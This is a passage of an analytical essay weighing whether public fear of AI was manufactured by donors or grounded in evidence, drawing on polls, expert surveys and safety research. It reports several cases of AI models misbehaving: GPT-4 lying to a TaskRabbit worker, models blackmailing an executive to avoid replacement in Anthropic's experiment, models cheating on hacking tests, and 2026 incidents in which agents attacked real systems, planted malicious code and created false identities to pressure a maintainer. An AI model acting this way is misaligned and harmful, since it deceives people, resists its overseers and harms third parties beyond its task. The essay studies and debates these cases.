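Monmouth University's older series of polls offers limited evidence on this question. In 2015, 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten humanity's existence. By January 2023, two months before the pause letter, 55% were. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were already giving public warnings by 2015, so the people who were worried then hadn't necessarily thought of the danger by themselves. But Open Philanthropy made its first grant on AI risk only that year, so a large part of the public was open to the idea before the donors had spent much on it.

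The years after 2023 fit Sacks's theory worse. Donors gave more to AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, yet concern in Pew's series stayed flat. In a series by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. In November 2025, when Sacks complained that money had reshaped the American debate, both series were at their lowest since 2023.

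Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes then worsened again after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults, and nearly half of those under 30, now think AI does more harm than good. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly.

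*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys that used random samples, leaving out the many polls that anyone can sign up to answer. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, although the wording affected the results because many people choose a neutral answer when they can. In one of the surveys, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one. The worry is common in both parties, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans mainly concerned in Pew's latest survey.

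This persistence also makes "panic" a poor description of the public mood. Goode and Ben-Yehuda expect a moral panic to flare up and subside quickly, but about half of Americans have been mainly concerned about AI for more than three years.

### Jobs, mostly

If donors had bought the public's distrust, one would expect people to fear what the donors fear. Matthew Adelstein, the student who defends EA, told Roytburg that the public mostly worries about different things than the billionaires do, such as cheating, bias and job loss.

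The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, came to the same conclusion. It found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Seismic belongs to the movement, so the finding is in one sense an admission of failure. It is also convenient for marketers, because it suggests that the movement needs more marketing.

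Public fear about work is strong. Almost two-thirds of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and only 5% expect it to increase them, according to Stanford HAI. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried about technology making their own jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. People had reasons for this fear without donors suggesting it. Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and employers have since announced layoffs that they attribute to AI.

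Most Americans say they are concerned about the larger danger when asked about it directly. Roser reports that when Quinnipiac University asked in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. But such a question prompts people to think about the danger, and it is easy to say that one is somewhat concerned. Ranking is a harder test, because a person who ranks extinction last may still be worried about it.

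A poll from June 2026 suggests that the order may be changing. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* lists loss of human control over advanced AI among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The poll is poor evidence of what the public feared in 2023, because people had since seen another three years of AI progress.

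### Testing the message

Weiss-Blatt's articles on the "AI Panic Campaign", from the autumn of 2023, described two small groups that were deliberately trying to change public opinion, the Campaign for AI Safety in Australia and the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands. Both had used online surveys to find which phrases and arguments made people take the danger more seriously or support tighter limits on AI. This is good evidence that some campaigners chose their words for effect. But political parties and companies also test their messages, and a group that tests a message still has to get millions of people to hear it.

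The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments that tested whether such messages work, though their main purpose was to examine the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports results from 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

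The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

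The headlines about extinction did make people take extinction more seriously. On a five-point scale, they raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

The evidence of distraction was weak. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The third and largest study found no such drop. People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

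One result slightly supports Sacks. In the first study, reading about extinction also raised people's estimate of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. Frightening stories about the far future might therefore make people more suspicious of AI in general, which would explain how donors could raise fear of immediate harms by paying for warnings about extinction. But the effect shrank in the third study and was no longer significant after the correction.

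Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people read five headlines, so they couldn't tell how long the effect lasts or what years of headlines would do. Their participants had signed up for online studies and were balanced for ideology and gender, but they weren't a random sample of the public. The experiments also don't show whether discussion of extinction crowds out other subjects in ministers' schedules or Senate hearings, where time is much more limited than a reader's capacity for worry.

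### The videos of 2025 and 2026

The donors' network eventually began campaigning to a mass audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer called this a change of strategy for a movement that had long concentrated on elite institutions. That earlier focus fits Karnofsky's 2016 warning that publicity could lead to bad regulation. The large public campaigns came well after the Bletchley summit and Biden's executive order.

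ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got far more views from videos it paid for than from its own YouTube channel. All the videos on the channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views combined. One video that it paid an established creator to make in 2025 got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since launching a digital media programme in 2025 and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

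These are respectable audiences for videos about AI, but they are small compared with the change in Pew's surveys between 2022 and 2023, when the share of Americans who were mainly concerned rose by 14 points, or more than 35 million adults. The videos may have contributed to the worsening of opinion in 2026, but so may rising fear about jobs and the fights over data centres. The published view counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind.

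Some of the material does deserve the critics' suspicion. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then drew 10 million views. Weiss-Blatt has objected that *The AI Doc*, a documentary released in March 2026, uses the same experiment but leaves out how hard Anthropic's researchers worked to produce the blackmail. The film's trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April.

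Paying for a popular presenter doesn't mean the presenter will come to share the funder's view either. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode with ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes all the competing views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

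## What evidence governments had in 2023, and what came later

Even if donors had little to do with the public's fear, it could still have been baseless. The first step in testing that is to establish what officials could have known in 2023.

### What testers found in GPT-4

The best public evidence about the leading model came from OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's risks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored around the bottom 10%. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later argued that OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with an unusually weak group, and estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile of people who sat a July exam. Even so, the improvement was large, and politicians could see it by asking both models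 the same question.

For the system card, Paul Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The testers found that it could not, though they had only early versions of the model and had not trained it for these tasks. In one trial, with some help from the testers, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Other outside experts found that GPT-4 could speed up research on dangerous chemicals by finding obscure public information, though this was not enough to build a weapon.

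Officials therefore had no evidence that any existing model could escape human control. They knew this partly from Christiano's organisation, which reported that the model had failed, although Christiano had ties to the donors and took the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. Officials could not predict from the tests what the next model would do.

### From goals to catastrophe

The case that AI could cause human extinction rested mainly on argument. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro reasoned that a capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal, because all of these would help it achieve that goal. On this view, a machine could resist being switched off even if nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

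Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six steps in a report he completed in 2021. He estimated how likely each step was by 2070 if the earlier ones held.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% |
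| Some unsafe systems seek power over people in damaging ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. Splitting the argument into steps makes it easy to see where people disagree. Someone who gives the third and fifth steps a 10% chance each gets a total of about 0.3%, while someone who gives them 80% each gets about 20%. This sensitivity is also a weakness, because the figures were one person's judgements and no experiment in 2023 could have settled them.

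Experiments did support one part of the argument, that training can produce behaviour its designers did not want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. But this was a toy example, and it was far from obvious that the language models of 2023 had lasting goals of any kind.

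### Hinton, Bengio and the dissenters

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had the same public evidence as everyone else, but they better understood how the models worked. Hinton said in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer believed this. One of his reasons was that identical copies of a model can each learn something different and share it at once, which people can't do. In July, Bengio told the Senate that researchers had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but that he now thought it might take only years or decades.

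Yann LeCun disagreed. He thought that systems trained to predict the next word lacked even a cat's understanding of the physical world, and would never reach human-level intelligence without a different design. He also denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and argued that engineers would gradually make AI safer, as they had done with jet engines. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep learning team, said in June that he couldn't see how AI would cause extinction.

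In December 2023, after the governments had acted, Ng described an informal test. He gave GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and reminded it that humans were the main source of them. It never used the command, however he worded the request, and instead proposed measures such as a publicity campaign. This was fair evidence about GPT-4, but Hinton and Bengio were mainly worried about its successors.

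LeCun's argument about design was the more important one for governments. Nobody could prove his forecast or Hinton's in 2023. If LeCun was right, governments could wait years for better evidence, but if Hinton was right about the pace of progress, they needed to learn how to test models before the dangerous ones arrived.

### The survey behind the headlines

The most quoted statistic in spring 2023 was that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. Tristan Harris mentioned the survey behind it three times in "The AI Dilemma" and promoted the talk with a picture of a crashed aeroplane. In April, Weiss-Blatt examined the data and called the claim false.

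AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had run the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, among people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Only 738 people, or 17%, replied, and the group asked random subsets of them the extinction questions. One question, answered by 149 people, was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Another, answered by 162, was how likely the same outcome was to result from people being unable to control advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had found that only 81 people gave a probability of 10% or higher.

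The famous statistic appears to come from the question about control, since 81 is half of 162. Harris was therefore wrong to imply that half of more than 700 researchers had said this. The median answer to the other question was 5%, so campaigners had chosen the more frightening of the two results.

The small number of answers was a less serious problem than Weiss-Blatt suggested. A random sample of 162 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points for a result of 50%. The low response rate was more worrying, because people who feared AI may have been more likely to reply. Weiss-Blatt also objected that the questions were vague and had no time frame, and that the group's funders included Open Philanthropy and other donors concerned about existential risk. Katja Grace, who led the survey, had written that AI seemed fairly likely to destroy humanity. Her views are a good reason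 to check how she worded the questions, though they don't invalidate the respondents' answers.

### What the larger survey repaired

In October 2023 the same group surveyed people who had published at six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results the following January, too late to inform the Bletchley summit or Biden's order.

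| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Chance of extinction or similar from AI advances | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| Chance of the same from inability to control AI | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 answers) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 answers) |
| Share giving "extremely bad" long-run outcomes at least a 10% chance | 48% | 38% |

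The larger survey dealt with the problem of sample size, and the two medians did not change. It also added a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, which again had a median of 5%. To limit bias in who responded, the researchers kept their invitations vague and paid participants $50. They found no sign of a large bias, but the response rate was slightly lower than before. Response rates in other surveys of the field are not much higher. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a rate of 20% for a separate survey of machine learning researchers.

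If researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome were three times as likely to reply as the rest, their true share would be about 17%, not 38%. That would still be a large minority for such a drastic outcome.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Respondents gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. They warn against treating AI experts as reliable forecasters. The survey is better evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously than of how large the danger was.

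Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a similar complaint, that the second survey's links to EA funders may have influenced how it framed extinction. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask AI researchers directly whether they think existential risk is a concern. That is reasonable if people also quote the other answers. About 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and more respondents wanted AI progress to speed up than to slow down. Yet 70% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

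Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* later reported survey results on what worried researchers most about AI. Only 3% mentioned existential risk, though more mentioned controlling advanced systems. This left the question open, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about who is using AI today. The two kinds of survey therefore don't contradict each other.

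The British government knew that experts disagreed. Its discussion paper for the Bletchley summit said that many experts thought a catastrophic loss of control very unlikely, and that some thought talk of it distracted from present harms. Another government paper that month concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. That lack of evidence was a much better reason to fund a laboratory that could collect it, as Britain did, than to ban AI.

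### Predictions that can be scored

Later events can't improve the evidence officials had in 2023. But people who call the fear unfounded often also mean that the danger does not exist, and later events are relevant to that claim.

In his June 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen demanded a testable hypothesis and asked, "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" Extinction itself can't be tested, but the Alignment Research Center had already tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and the result was negative. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the same ability, according to its blog. A model passing these tests would be one sign of the danger Andreessen asked about, though not proof that catastrophe is coming.

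Some other predictions, most of them from 2023, are specific enough to check.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| By 2043 some leading systems will find unexpected ways to achieve goals (82% of researchers in the 2023 survey thought this likely) | AISI reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all its tests of hacking ability |
| Any model trained with more than 10^23 operations risks doom (an early version of Stop AI's website) | Many models have passed this level without a catastrophe |
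| Machines will outperform people at every task by 2027 (researchers gave this a 10% chance) | Not yet due |
| Humanity may not survive the decade (Connor Leahy) | Not yet due |

The forecast about unexpected methods is relevant to control, but it was easy to make because the boat-racing program had already used such a method in 2016. The same researchers rated power-seeking the least likely of eleven traits for AI systems to have by 2043, and their median estimate of its likelihood was below 50%.

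### Models that proved harmless

Some campaigners wanted to forbid models that turned out to do no great harm. The Center for AI Safety's proposed limit of 10^23 operations, the lowest that Weiss-Blatt collected, would have kept Meta from releasing Llama 2 as an open model. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, called for urgent government action to stop that model's release but later changed his position. The International Center for Future Generations wanted to prohibit the open release of models trained with 10^25 operations or more.

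The first limit was low. Training a language model takes about six operations per adjustable number for each piece of text in its training data. The largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion such numbers and was trained on two trillion pieces of text, so its training took roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, which would have put it above the limit. GPT-3, from 2020, would also have been above it, and the smallest version of Llama 2 would have been just below.

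Nobody has linked Llama 2 to a catastrophe, and students and small companies that could not have trained such a model were able to study and adapt it. A ban would have prevented that, with no obvious gain in safety. The investor Rohit Krishnan said the proposed limit was "always just a bit higher than where we are today", which is a fair criticism of campaigners who kept moving it. When the Future of Life Institute proposed strict rules for models above 10^25 operations, it said the rules would apply to fewer than ten systems. By December 2025, according to Weiss-Blatt, dozens of models had passed that level.

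Campaigners could reply that a precaution can be sensible even if the danger never appears. That defends a testing requirement better than a ban, because a test would have shown that Llama 2 was not dangerous. Neither the US nor the UK government adopted the bans, so this record counts against the campaigners' judgement more than the governments'.

### The blackmail experiment

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers deliberately tried to make models misbehave, and the result became the most disputed evidence in the debate. *Agentic Misalignment* describes how they gave models control of a fictional company's email. The model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. In the best-known version, the researchers had also told it to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair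 in 96% of trials.

Weiss-Blatt objects that *The AI Doc* presents this as something the model learned to do on its own, when the researchers had gone through hundreds of prompts to get it. She is right about the film. Anthropic says its researchers deliberately closed off other options by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers said they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". David Sacks took up the objection in spring 2026, in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*.

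Still, the researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone. The misbehaviour disappeared when they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, but either one alone was enough to bring it back. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes a post by Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, who said he had been shocked when prompts developed on Claude also worked on other companies' models. GPT-4.1 used blackmail in 80% of trials and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, but GPT-4o did so in only 15%.

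*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* gives the best reply to Weiss-Blatt: such tests are meant to show what a model can do and under what conditions, not what it usually does. Crash tests are contrived for the same reason. The article also concedes that researchers need to measure how hard it is to produce the behaviour, since behaviour that takes hundreds of attempts to produce is less alarming than behaviour that appears on the first. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no case of the behaviour in real use.

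The critics have better evidence about motive. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose of the experiment was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people". Willison (2026) published the remark on his blog. It shows that someone at the company designed the experiment partly for its political effect, as the critics suspect. But Anthropic published its methods, so anyone could check how far the researchers had arranged the outcome.

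Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human?* (2026) extends the suspicion to the whole field, arguing that safety researchers must find evidence of danger to keep their funding and the public's attention. The incentive is real, but researchers do publish reassuring results. For example, Britain's institute tested four leading models for signs that they would sabotage AI safety research and reported no confirmed case (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

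Anthropic later traced the blackmail to texts about evil AI in the models' training data, and wrote new data to counter it. According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model released since October 2025 has scored zero on the test. This suggests that developers can correct such behaviour once they have found it, though there may be other kinds they haven't found.

### Real systems in 2026

The next evidence was Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four accidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a contractor's misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

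Anthropic had said in July that these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after rerunning parts of the worst incident with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue its task. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack.

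Britain's institute, AISI, also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says that on 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. Agents had been taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI were involved, and that agents had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, rather than exposing it through a misconfiguration, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

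In October AISI published its investigation into why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. The problem extends beyond one company. In September the institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

These incidents count against Andreessen's assurance that AI is simply code that people control. They also resemble part of the 2023 argument, in which a capable system harms people because they are in the way of its task, but they fall far short of the full argument. People had told the models to carry out hacking exercises and had switched off safeguards that ordinary users would have faced. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no attempt to hide what the models had done and no cooperation between them. One model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real,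 though it carried on in most reruns.

Anthropic has an interest in how people read its report, in which it also argues for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. But a company has little to gain from announcing that its product attacked strangers and that its pre-release checks gave no warning. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an outside testing group, investigate all four incidents, with access to the transcripts and employees.
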